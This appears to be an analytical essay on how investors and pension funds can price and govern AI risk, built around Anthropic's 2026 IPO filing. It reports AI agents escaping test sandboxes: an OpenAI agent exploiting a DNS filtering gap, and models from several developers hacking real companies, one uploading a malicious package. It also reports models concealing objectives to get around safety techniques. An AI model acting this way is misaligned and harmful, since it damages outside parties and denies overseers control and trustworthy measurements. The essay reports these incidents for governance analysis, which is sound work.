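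Suppose a bank uses AI to approve mortgages. Lending is its core business, so the bank belongs in the high group. Its annual report names a board committee for AI and links to a public AI policy, which satisfies part of the governance pillar. But the report doesn't mention any check for biased rejections, so the bank falls short on risk management. The analyst would ask the bank whether auditors review its AI, and would meanwhile assume a higher chance of a discrimination suit. Such a suit is plausible, given a finding cited by Railpen that American lenders using AI rejected applicants from ethnic minorities 40 to 80% more often than white applicants in similar financial positions.

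A bank could meet many of Railpen's criteria just by writing documents. Amundi is more helpful on what should count as evidence. It separates safety evaluations, which test how a model behaves, from audits, which test whether the company's procedures work as claimed. A developer that names the dangers it tested for and publishes the results offers much stronger evidence than one that merely mentions "testing". A deployer should test the tool on its own customers and in its own workflow rather than rely on the developer's results. Amundi also treats it as a bad sign if a safety team can only advise and has no power to delay a launch.

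The third source, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades the developers. The Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the latest edition, published in July, seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Elon Musk's xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and failed. On existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival, the best grade was a D+.

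| Framework | Companies covered | What the analyst gets | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railpen | Developers and deployers | Eight indicators, with questions to ask | Loss of control; power to stop a release |
| Amundi | Developers and deployers | Examples of strong and weak evidence | No grades for comparing companies |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine developers | Grades in six areas, with trends | Nothing after 3 June 2026; no link to money |

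The index is the only one of the three that lets an investor compare Anthropic with Meta at a glance, but its grades partly measure how much a company discloses. The five companies that answered the Institute's survey took the top five places. This may be because companies that disclose more are also safer, or because the experts could give credit only for what they could see.

Events after June made it harder to use the grades as forecasts. By the end of September, each of the four top-graded companies had disclosed or confirmed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Careful companies may simply find and report more of these incidents, but an analyst still can't assume that a C+ means a lower probability of an accident.

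### Who can stop a release, and who pays

Rohan Sharma, who works on international AI standards, proposes a more practical way to judge a developer. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a launch that the safety team wants to postpone after the company has promised delivery to customers and reserved the computing capacity. He offers three tests of whether its safety commitments would survive:

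- **Authority.** The company should specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work restarts and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause must record the reasons before the release.
- **Money.** The company must be able to afford the delay.
- **Consequences.** If managers bypass the rules, a board committee must hear of it promptly, and the people responsible must face penalties set in advance.

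For the money test, Sharma suggests asking the finance chief, before the board approves a launch, to model a 90-day delay. The exercise should show which computing bills would continue, what the company would owe customers, and what would happen to its cash and its executives' pay. He offers the 90 days as a stress test, not as a standard length for a pause.

Here is the test with invented numbers. A developer has $20 billion in cash. It spends $4 billion a month and takes in $2.5 billion, and it expects a new model to add $500 million a month from launch day. If the model launches on time, the company will have $17 billion left after three months. If the launch slips by three months, it will have $15.5 billion. If its lenders require it to keep at least $16 billion, a safety team that used its authority to delay the launch for those three months would put the company in breach of its loans,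 even with $15.5 billion in cash.

### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent was working on a search task in an OpenAI training run. OpenAI had routed the agent's traffic to a stored copy of the web, but the agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, and used it to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and ended it on 1 October.

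OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). More worryingly, the agent tried to escape even though OpenAI's training already penalised such attempts.

OpenAI partly passes the test on authority. It named the evidence that triggered the pause, and before restarting, it required engineers to confirm the fix and attack the system again to look for other gaps. Staff can also stop a single run quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, describes alerts that go to the safety, security and research teams at once. OpenAI expects those teams to stop the activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes.

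The power to override is less reassuring. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dating from 2025, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. In September the leaders wanted to pause. Nobody outside knows what would have happened if the safety group had wanted a pause and the leaders had not. The Future of Life Institute had already urged OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to override the group. (Anthropic has a version of the same problem. Its chief executive is one of two people who make the final decision on whether its risk assessments are good enough, as Sharma points out, although some cases also need approval from its board and a separate trust.)

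The money test is harder to score. ChatGPT and the paid service for software developers kept running throughout, so OpenAI gave up little immediate revenue. The episode lasted 11 days, about an eighth of the 90-day delay in Sharma's stress test. But OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research from the security work that followed an earlier incident, and it estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI can evidently withstand a short pause in research, but a 90-day delay to a product would be harder to withstand for a company with heavy losses and trouble raising its latest round of money.

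There is almost no evidence about whether managers who break rules face consequences. OpenAI decided not to resume the training run in which the agent escaped, but no manager is known to have broken a rule in that episode.

OpenAI has behaved better than its promises on pausing its work. The Future of Life Institute found in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases making them depend on what competitors did. OpenAI then paused some of its work twice in three months without waiting for anyone else. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again. Anyone valuing OpenAI before it lists should therefore treat pauses as a running cost.

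### Tests that reached real companies

Other developers had similar incidents that summer. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which its Claude models had entered real systems. Anthropic's own *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

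Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) makes the fair point that Anthropic's models did not technically escape, since people had given them internet access by mistake. Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported that a Meta model hacked another company during testing (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026). The Indian Express reported that Google's model hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

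So far the costs look small. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused training it considered non-essential. If each engineer costs $1 million a year (an invented figure), that comes to $150 million a year, or about 0.01% of the company's value when it went public in November. Investors bought the shares even though Anthropic's prospectus had warned them about the risks of its technology and the incidents had been public for months.

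Regulators may also add to a developer's costs. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. The reported plan does not include Meta or Google. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market. That would hurt more, since a developer that makes 20% of its sales in Europe would be risking all of that revenue.

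The EU's AI Act may not cover these tests. Some lawyers argue that they fall under its research exemption, The Next Web reported in October in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its duties under the Act, applies to models it has released and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the risk comes from getting around oversight. An agent that gets past network controls fits that description fairly well, so OpenAI may find it awkward to argue that the Act doesn't apply to its tests.

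President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so an analyst would probably assume that federal penalties are less likely there.

### A worked valuation

All the numbers in this example are hypothetical. A listed AI developer is worth $500 billion and has annual revenue of $40 billion. Its analyst worries that an AI agent will escape during a test and damage other companies' systems, doing $50 billion of harm. She puts the chance at 2% a year. If it happens, she expects these costs:

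| Cost to the developer | Hypothetical amount | How she gets there |
|---|---|---|
| EU fine | $1.2 billion | The maximum, 3% of $40 billion |
| Lawsuits | $3 billion | Most victims can't prove who caused their loss |
| Lost customers | $2 billion | 10% of revenue for a year, half of it profit |
| Delayed release | $1.5 billion | 90 days of lost profit and idle computers |
| Insurance and security | $0.3 billion | Higher premiums and extra staff |
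| **Total** | **$8 billion** | **1.6% of the company's value** |

The expected loss is 2% of $8 billion, or $160 million a year. To turn a yearly loss into a change in price, she divides it by the return investors require, say 8%, assuming the risk stays the same indefinitely. The result is $2 billion, or 0.4% of the company's value. A share she would otherwise value at $100 is worth $99.60.

The expected harm to everyone else is far larger. Victims recover $3 billion and bear the other $47 billion themselves, which at a 2% chance comes to $940 million a year. (Some of that may fall on other companies in the same investor's portfolio, which a valuation of one company leaves out.)

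This gap affects the developer's incentives. Suppose a better test environment would halve the chance of an escape and cost $200 million a year. It would save the company only $80 million a year, so managers who care only about profit would turn it down, even though it would spare the victims $470 million.

Even the maximum EU fine would have little effect on the company's value. The Act ties the fine to revenue, while investors value a fast-growing developer at many times its revenue. This company is worth 12.5 times its revenue, so a fine of 3% of revenue would reduce its value by 0.24%. At 30 times revenue, the reduction would be 0.1%.

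Strict liability would change much more, because a company would have to pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. If the developer had to pay for all $50 billion, its total cost would rise to $55 billion and its expected loss to $1.1 billion a year. Halving the risk would then save it $550 million a year, and the $200 million test environment would pay for itself.

Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies to take safety seriously* that strict liability might not work. It could also discourage developers from releasing open-source models and push them into their customers' lines of business. A developer can't pay out more than it has, so the rule is weakest for the largest accidents.

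The analyst's $8 billion may be too low. If the accident made investors doubt the developer's technology, as Bard's mistake did, a 9% fall in the shares would cost them $45 billion, nearly as much as the harm itself. But Alphabet's shares soon recovered, so a pension fund that held them throughout had no lasting loss.

Some investors skip this arithmetic and demand a higher return from companies that worry them. This method is much cruder than it looks. For a company with steady profits, raising the required return from 8% to 8.5% cuts the value by about 6%, nearly fifteen times the cut the analyst calculated. The cut is even larger for a fast-growing company.

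A rare but severe loss matters more for how many shares to hold than for the price. Suppose there is a small chance that a government bans an AI developer's main product and the shares lose 60% of their value. A fund with 5% of its money in the company would then lose 3% of its total value. If the trustees will not accept a loss of more than 2% from any single event, the fund can put at most 3.3% of its money in the company. An index fund can't reduce its holding in this way.

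### Catastrophes that share prices may not reflect

The method breaks down for the worst outcomes. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if the world carries on and nothing if AI destroys the financial system. An investor who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% should still be willing to pay $100, even though the share's expected value is $90, because any cash she kept would also be worthless after the catastrophe. The share price therefore does not reflect her fear.

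She can't easily bet on her fear either. A trader who thinks a share is too expensive can sell it short, which means borrowing the share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. But if the price falls because civilisation has collapsed, she can't collect her winnings or spend them. The bet works only if other investors become afraid before the catastrophe. This problem applies only to extreme events. Markets can still price an accident that ruins one developer but leaves the financial system working.

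Economists have looked for signs of these beliefs in interest rates instead. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either way, borrowers have to offer more to attract their money. In a simple version of the standard model,

*r = ρ + γg + h*

where *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer, and *h* is the yearly chance of extinction. Take *ρ* as 1%, *γ* as 1 and *g* as 2%, with no risk of extinction, and the rate is 3%. If people expect AI to raise growth to 10% a year, the rate goes up to 11%. If they expect ordinary growth and a 3% yearly chance of extinction, it goes up to 6%. So a high rate would suggest that investors expect something dramatic, without revealing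 whether they expect it to be good or bad.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish developed this argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. They found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term rates across countries. In early 2023, they concluded that rates were too low for markets to expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within about 30 years.

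Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) examines how American bond yields moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means that investors either lowered their expectations of growth or came to think extreme outcomes, such as extinction or near-unlimited abundance, were less likely.

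Both results suggest that bond investors were not expecting a catastrophe, but they are weak evidence about whether one is coming. Interest rates also respond to government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks, and only a few major models came out in those two years. Investors who do fear a catastrophe can't do much to move rates. They would have to borrow heavily for decades and spend the money now, which few banks would allow and no pension fund could do.

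## Risks that fall on the whole portfolio

A valuation of one company leaves out the harm that company does to an investor's other holdings. Someone who owns shares only in the AI developer can ignore that harm, but a pension fund with thousands of holdings probably owns shares in some of the companies harmed.

Spreading money across many companies protects a fund from some AI risks, but not from portfolio-wide risks, which hit many holdings at once. For example, a fund might hold equal stakes in 100 companies, each with a 2% chance this year of an AI accident that wipes out 30% of its value. If the accidents are unrelated, the fund should expect about two of them and a small loss of 0.6%. If all 100 companies run on the same AI model and would fail together, the expected loss is still 0.6%, but the fund has a 2% chance of losing 30% of its total value. Buying more companies that use the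 same model wouldn't reduce that risk.

Makinde and Lee's *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* lists legal costs and lost customers among the risks to a single company, and job losses and the control of AI systems among those that spread across sectors. American pension funds have mostly considered the risks to individual companies. The San Francisco and Vermont pension funds were the first public funds in the United States to mention AI in their voting policies, and both treat it as a risk to individual firms, according to *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026).

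### The universal owner argument

Railpen calls itself a universal owner, meaning an investor so large and diversified that it owns a slice of nearly the whole economy. Its head of investment stewardship, Caroline Escott, told IPE, a pensions magazine, that it therefore has a duty to members to act on risks to the wider economy. The argument behind that view goes like this:

1. An investor who owns nearly everything bears part of the cost when one of its companies harms others.
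2. That cost can be larger than the investor's share of what the company gains.
3. The investor wants its whole portfolio, and not any one holding, to be worth as much as possible.
4. So it should sometimes want a company to do less harm, even if that company's shares lose value.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is true only some of the time. Imagine that a developer gains $50 billion by skipping a safeguard, and that the expected harm to everyone else is $80 billion. The table shows how four investors would fare. (All the figures are invented.)

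| Investor | Share of the gain | Share of the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns 1% of the developer and nothing else | $0.5 billion | None | Gains $0.5 billion |
| Owns 1% of everything; all the harm falls on its holdings | $0.5 billion | $0.8 billion | Loses $0.3 billion |
| Owns 1% of everything listed; $30 billion of the harm falls on listed companies | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion | Gains $0.2 billion |
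| Technology fund with 1% of the developer and 0.1% of everything else; all the harm falls on its holdings | $0.5 billion | $0.08 billion | Gains $0.42 billion |

The second investor should want the safeguard. The third should be glad that the developer skipped it, although society is still $30 billion worse off ($80 billion of harm minus the $50 billion gain). An investor with an equal share of every listed company will object only if more than $50 billion of the harm (62.5%) falls on those companies.

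Simkovic (2024) argues that an owner's interest matches society's only when the owner's share of the profit is close to its share of the harm, and proposes giving bonus votes to owners whose stakes are large enough to meet that condition.

A large fund manager runs hundreds of funds and usually votes all their shares the same way, so a vote that helps its broad funds may hurt its technology funds. Madison Condon (2021) points out in *Externalities and the Common Owner* that a pension fund that pays all its members from one pot doesn't have this conflict.

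Madison Condon, a lawyer, also worked the argument through for climate change. If BlackRock forced Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, and their shares fell by 20% as a result, BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion. Under a standard economic model of climate damage, the cuts would spare its portfolio $9.7 billion of harm, for a net gain of $3.4 billion. Condon calls this an oversimplification because it leaves out how supply and demand would respond. If other companies pumped the missing oil, much of the benefit would disappear. The same could happen in AI if one developer adopted a safeguard and a rival skipped it.

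### Harm that never reaches the portfolio

In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023), the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita doubts that index funds will do much for the climate, and most of his reasons apply to AI. He cites an estimate that listed companies contributed only slightly more than 25% of American GDP in 2019. If the harm from AI fell in the same proportion, listed companies would bear $20 billion of the $80 billion in the example. A universal owner would then object only if the harm was more than four times the developer's gain.

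Geography also limits the argument. An estimate in ProMarket (2022) suggests that an American index fund run by Vanguard takes into account less than half of the world's climate costs, because it holds so little in the countries that will suffer most. AI may follow a similar pattern. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams observe that the wealth it creates is concentrated where the computing power is, while the risks are global. The United States and China have 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.

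Some of the harm may even make shareholders richer, so an owner who looks only at the portfolio could welcome it. If companies replace $10 billion of wages with $3 billion of AI services, their owners are $7 billion better off, at least until the people who lost their jobs start spending less.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a pension fund owns more than listed shares. It may hold government bonds, offices and private companies, all of which depend on people having jobs and paying taxes. Counting these assets brings some of the missing harm back into the calculation. It still leaves out a pensioner who loses her savings to a voice-cloning scam, unless such fraud becomes common enough to damage banks. Otherwise, her loss counts only if the fund considers harm to people as well as returns, and whether the law allows that varies from place to place, as described earlier.

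One of Tallarita's objections, that discounting shrinks the present value of distant benefits, is much weaker for AI than for climate change. He asks how much the owner of 1% of the world economy should spend today to gain the whole market $1 trillion in 2150. The answer is $809 million if the owner discounts the future at 2% a year, but less than $2 million at 7%, a rate closer to what stock markets use. But AI could do serious damage within a decade. To prevent $1 trillion of harm ten years from now, the same owner should spend up to $8.2 billion at 2% and $5.1 billion at 7%, a reduction of only about 40%.

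### Why managers may not act on it

Clients usually judge an asset manager against its rivals or an index. A safeguard that lifts the whole market also lifts the rivals' returns, so the manager who obtains it looks no better by comparison. If a manager with 1% of the market saves its clients the $300 million in the example, a 0.05% fee on that sum earns it an extra $150,000 a year, about the pay of one analyst.

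The asset owners who hire managers have better reasons to care. A pension fund pays its members out of what its investments earn, and beating another fund doesn't help if both have lost money. Federated Hermes' *Stewardship 2026 Outlook* (2025) therefore argues that universal owners should look at absolute returns as well as relative performance, though Federated Hermes sells stewardship services and so has an interest in saying this. Jon Lukomnik, who used to oversee investments for New York City's pension systems, attributes 75 to 94% of the variability in institutions' returns to the general level of the market. This gives owners a good reason to worry about the market, but it doesn't show that they can influence it.

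If owners want managers to act on these risks, they have to write that into the mandate and check that managers do it. There are signs that owners do check, as a larger proportion of the PRI's asset-owner members were assessing in 2025 how managers analyse risks to the whole system, though the examples given were climate change and the loss of nature.

### Why the harm is hard to measure

The $80 billion in the example is made up, and an investor would struggle to replace it with a real number. Condon could at least use an existing model of climate damage. An opinion article in Institutional Investor notes that there is no equivalent of an audited financial statement for how an AI model behaves under stress.

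Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams reply that investors can't wait for good evidence, because the damage has usually happened by the time that evidence exists. They think evidence need only be timely, useful and roughly right about the direction. This is persuasive when the harm is obviously much larger than the gain, but less so for rare disasters, where the answer depends on how likely the disaster is.

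Suppose the world's listed companies are worth $100 trillion and skipping the safeguard creates a 0.1% chance of an event that halves their value. The expected loss is $50 billion, the same amount the developer gains. At a 0.01% chance, the expected loss is $5 billion, and a universal owner should let the developer go ahead. At 1%, it is $500 billion, and the owner should fight hard for the safeguard. No one can yet estimate the chance well enough to know which of these cases applies.

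In a poll at the PRI's 20th anniversary event in London, 66% of respondents thought AI could do at least as much damage as climate change over the next five years. People who attend these events already worry about such risks, so the poll is better evidence of what responsible investors fear than of how large the danger is.

### Who asked investors to decide?

A worker who joins a pension plan hasn't chosen its asset manager to decide how fast AI should develop. Madison Condon makes the case for universal owners but acknowledges that their power over companies may be a form of unaccountable private governance.

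Alex Friedman, a co-founder of the data company Novata, takes the opposite view in *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda* (2026). He argues that when states can't agree, large diversified asset owners are the only bodies able to impose the constraints that AI needs. But being able to constrain a company doesn't give them permission to do so, and a fund that owns little in poor countries is an odd choice to act on those countries' behalf.

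A narrower defence is that a shareholder who asks a company to pay for a safeguard isn't making law, and that the manager must either vote the shares or abstain and leave the decision to others. The objection still has force against a manager with millions of clients who want different things, but it has less against a pension fund whose members elected its trustees, or a state fund whose government answers to voters.

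Tallarita warns that if people believe index funds will solve the problem, they may be less willing to support regulation, which could do far more. In that case, even a well-meaning universal owner could leave society worse off.

### How much of the index is AI

A universal owner also faces the more familiar risk that AI companies' shares could fall. Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX make up about a fifth of the MSCI World index of companies in rich countries, according to Caldecott's *What do investors believe about AI?* (2026). If all seven share prices fell by half and nothing else moved, the index would lose about 10%.

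On 1 September 2026 Norges Bank, which manages Norway's oil fund, answered questions from the Ministry of Finance in a letter. *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* explains that many of the largest companies depend on the same things: the return on AI infrastructure, American technology regulation and access to advanced chips. A shock to any of these could therefore affect a large part of the index.

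The bank has twice tested what would happen if AI disappointed investors. In its 2024 scenario, the fund lost 18% of its value. In a similar scenario a year later, after the index had become more concentrated, the fund lost 35%, or roughly $735 billion of its value of about $2.1 trillion.

Even so, Norges Bank advised against limiting how much of the index any company, sector or country can make up, for two main reasons. Limits might make the fund miss the companies with the best prospects. They are also too crude, because companies outside the technology sector also have share prices that depend on AI, and a limit may no longer apply to a company that splits in two, even though the fund's exposure hasn't changed.

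The second reason is the better one. In the bank's own figures since 1994, an index with no limit returned 8.80% a year, one that limited each company to 0.25% returned 8.67%, and one with a 3% limit returned 8.82%. These differences are small and come from a period when very large companies did well. But the limits hardly made returns steadier either, so the figures give little reason to adopt them.

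The historical evidence on concentration is mixed. The American market was similarly concentrated in the late 1960s and around 2000, and about a decade of weak returns followed each peak. Since 1926, however, average returns have been slightly better after periods of high concentration than after periods of low concentration. The bank concluded that the fund must accept the risk as a feature of an index that weights companies by market value. But it suggested considering more unlisted investments, which could spread the fund's money over other sources of risk.

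### Falling share prices and harm to society

In both of the bank's scenarios, AI earns less than investors expect, but it doesn't hurt anyone. Financial loss and harm to people are easy to confuse because "AI risk" can mean either, but they can move in opposite directions. The shares may crash if AI disappoints, even as fewer people lose their jobs, and they may soar if AI replaces workers faster than expected.

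Reducing one danger can also increase the other. If strict safety rules cut the value of the seven companies by 10%, an index fund with a fifth of its money in them would lose 2%. The fund would break even only if the other four-fifths of its holdings became 2.5% more valuable because the rules prevented accidents and disruption. An investor who mainly fears a fall in AI shares might oppose rules that a universal owner should want.

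Thomä and Caldecott (2026), in *Silicon Boundaries*, keep the dangers apart by giving each its own name. Transition risk is the chance that investments in AI lose value, for example because of regulation or a public backlash. Societal risk is the chance that AI destabilises society. Combining them gives four scenarios:

| Scenario | Transition risk | Societal risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
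| Goldilocks | Low | Low | The benefits of AI outweigh its harms |
| Luddite | High | Low | Regulation, backlash and poor economics hold AI back |
| Gilded Cage | Low | High | AI does serious harm but the industry keeps its profits |
| Icarus | High | High | Harm and investment losses arrive together |

The universal owner argument works best in Icarus, where the harm also hurts the portfolio. Gilded Cage resembles the example in which the investor gains $0.2 billion while society loses, so a fund that cared only about returns would have no reason to avoid it.

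### Silicon Boundaries

The scenarios are part of a larger project run jointly by the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group and the research organisation Theia Finance Labs. In this project, a Silicon Boundary is a threshold beyond which AI and related technologies contribute more to social instability than they bring in benefits. The idea comes from environmental science, where planetary boundaries mark how much change the Earth can take before it becomes unstable. The project uses the term "safe operating space" for the range between using too much AI and using too little. Using too little also has drawbacks, because people miss the benefits and data centres stand idle.

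The first version of the framework in Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* has 45 boundaries in nine categories, ranging from loneliness and disinformation to autonomous weapons and AI agents that nobody can switch off. Crossing one boundary can bring another closer. The boundaries can also move, unlike the temperature at which an ice sheet becomes unstable. Better regulation and training allow a society to absorb more AI before it reaches them, while a society with weak institutions reaches them sooner.

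An investor can use the framework to ask whether a company makes the safe operating space larger or smaller. In a draft assessment, Caldecott found that Anthropic directly touches on at least 20 of the 45 boundaries. Investors can use that list to choose subjects to raise with the company, but the count doesn't measure harm, since a company that touches on 20 boundaries lightly could do less harm than one that crosses a single boundary.

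The framework doesn't specify the boundaries. A diagram of climate risk in the March report shows a limit of 1.5°C, but the matching diagram for AI has question marks instead. Thomä and Caldecott acknowledge that they don't know at what level the costs exceed the benefits, and that this level probably differs between personal uses, such as social media, and uses such as healthcare.

Their estimates of the possible damage are very rough. They put the cost of mental ill health at about 2% of American GDP and think it could double, but much of that cost has nothing to do with technology. They also suggest that AI could raise unemployment rates by 5 to 10% in a pessimistic case, but they don't make clear whether they mean percent or percentage points. If unemployment starts at 5%, a 10% rise would take it to 5.5%, which would be a mild slowdown, while a rise of ten percentage points would take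 it to 15%, which would be a depression.

Some of the missing work is under way. The three-year programme announced in Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026) is meant to produce indicators, risk estimates and tools for investors. Until it does, a pension fund can use the framework to help decide which risks to worry about, but not to judge how serious each one is.

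### Writing down what an investor believes

Caldecott thinks investors should start by deciding how they want AI to develop. Many funds already have investment beliefs, which are short written statements of how they think markets work and how they will act on that view. He argues that beliefs about AI would help a fund choose its managers, write their mandates, vote, and exclude some companies. At a large conference of responsible investors in October 2026, he heard many calls for companies to have AI policies but very little about what the policies should contain.

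The Silicon Boundaries team published fifteen questions on which reasonable investors might disagree. Five are about the most advanced models, such as whether developers should slow down or accept independent audits. Three are about power, and seven are about how people use AI. With two possible answers to each question, there are 32,768 combinations, but certain answers tend to go together, and the team describes seven such sets of views. A "safety first" investor fears catastrophe most, a "security first" investor fears that a rival country will take a decisive lead, and a "growth first" investor fears moving too slowly.

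The differences matter when a fund has to vote. If a shareholder asked Alphabet to delay its next model until an outside auditor had tested it, a safety-first fund would probably vote yes and a growth-first fund no. A security-first fund might support the audit but not the delay. All three could call themselves responsible investors, so without written beliefs their members couldn't tell which kind of fund they had. Trustees could also consult members on a draft of these beliefs before adopting it, which would partly answer the complaint that nobody asked the members.

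But a fund can answer all fifteen questions without saying how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, or how much return it would give up to make one less likely. Two safety-first funds might put the chance at 0.01% and 1%. In the earlier example, the first fund would let the developer skip the safeguard and the second would fight to stop it. The questions have been public only since 29 October, so it is too early to know whether funds that answer them will vote any differently.

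## What AI developers must tell investors

A fund can act on its beliefs about AI only if it knows what developers are doing. Much of what it can learn comes from securities law, which protects people who buy shares, and from newer AI safety laws, which protect the public but also produce documents that investors can read.

### What American securities law requires

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company that sells shares to the public in the United States to file a registration statement. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances, its managers and its risks. Regulators don't decide whether the shares are a good investment, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has neither approved the shares nor checked the document's accuracy. Once listed, a company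 must file regular reports and announce certain events within days. The list of these events includes bankruptcy and a change of auditor but not AI accidents.

Much of the law depends on whether a fact is material. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court called a fact material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important because it significantly changes the "total mix" of information. For events that may never happen, *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) requires courts to weigh the probability against the size, so an unlikely disaster can be material. A 1% chance of losing a company worth $1.5 trillion is an expected loss of $15 billion, ten times what Anthropic paid to settle authors' piracy claims.

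This is financial materiality. American securities law doesn't ask about impact materiality, the importance of a company's effects on people and the environment whether or not they affect its value. If criminals use a model to defraud pensioners, the developer has to tell investors only if the fraud could cost shareholders something. (The EU's sustainability reporting rules ask the largest companies about both.)

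A company must answer the questions in the SEC's rules and add any fact needed to keep its answers from being misleading, but it does not have to reveal every material fact. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that pure silence does not violate the SEC's main rule against misleading statements.

One of the SEC's questions is about risk factors, which are descriptions of what could harm the company or its investors. A company whose risk factors fill more than 15 pages must also provide a summary of no more than two pages.

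### Why a warning protects the company

Suppose someone buys a share in Anthropic's offering for $83, and the price falls to $50 after an AI accident. She can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or omitted a material fact that the rules required. She doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. She could recover up to $33 a share, and similar claims on all 1.127 billion shares sold (Anthropic, 2026) could total about $37 billion. But if the company had clearly described that kind of accident, she would probably lose, because she had been warned of the risk before she bought the share.

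Lawyers include nearly every risk they can think of, because an extra paragraph of warning costs almost nothing and a missing one could cost billions. The length of a risk section is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous a company is. For example, Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words on its risk factors, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

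A risk warning gives a company much less legal protection if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed, although it had found a software fault that exposed the data of people using its social network, Google+. A federal appeals court let a shareholder lawsuit over this go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

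### Anthropic's 94 pages

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) counted about 94 pages of risk factors in the roughly 300-page document. Mills put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. At 250 words a minute, Anthropic's section would take more than four and a half hours to read.

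In the most quoted sentence of its SEC filing, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and outside it, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers and users lack appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints the sentence in full. It is more guarded than the headlines about it, because it describes the risk as a concern, makes it conditional on a lack of safeguards and gives no probability.

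An investor can learn more from the passages about past events. Anthropic calls its safeguards against misuse "incomplete" and acknowledges that they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It avoids Alphabet's mistake by saying that this has already happened. Anthropic also states that its most capable models have shown abilities that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and it discloses the break-ins during tests, which it had already made public.

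According to Nolan, Anthropic reports in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. The company warns that it may therefore become less able to measure how well the models follow human intentions. This passage matters most for disclosure because all the other safety statements in the prospectus depend on those measurements. If the measurements get worse, investors will be less well informed even if nobody at the company hides anything.

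Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of the company's code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. The company warns that a misbehaving model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into later models.

Anthropic warns that a catastrophic accident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". About a year earlier, Semafor had reported a shortage of insurance for AI companies and compared it to the early days of cyber insurance, when insurers lost heavily before they learned to price the risk. An uninsured loss directly reduces the company's value to shareholders.

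On 2 November Anthropic amended the filing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) highlights a new sentence disclosing that the company "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy, that of AI dramatically speeding up progress. This gave buyers specific news about the near future, with more than two weeks to consider it before the shares were priced.

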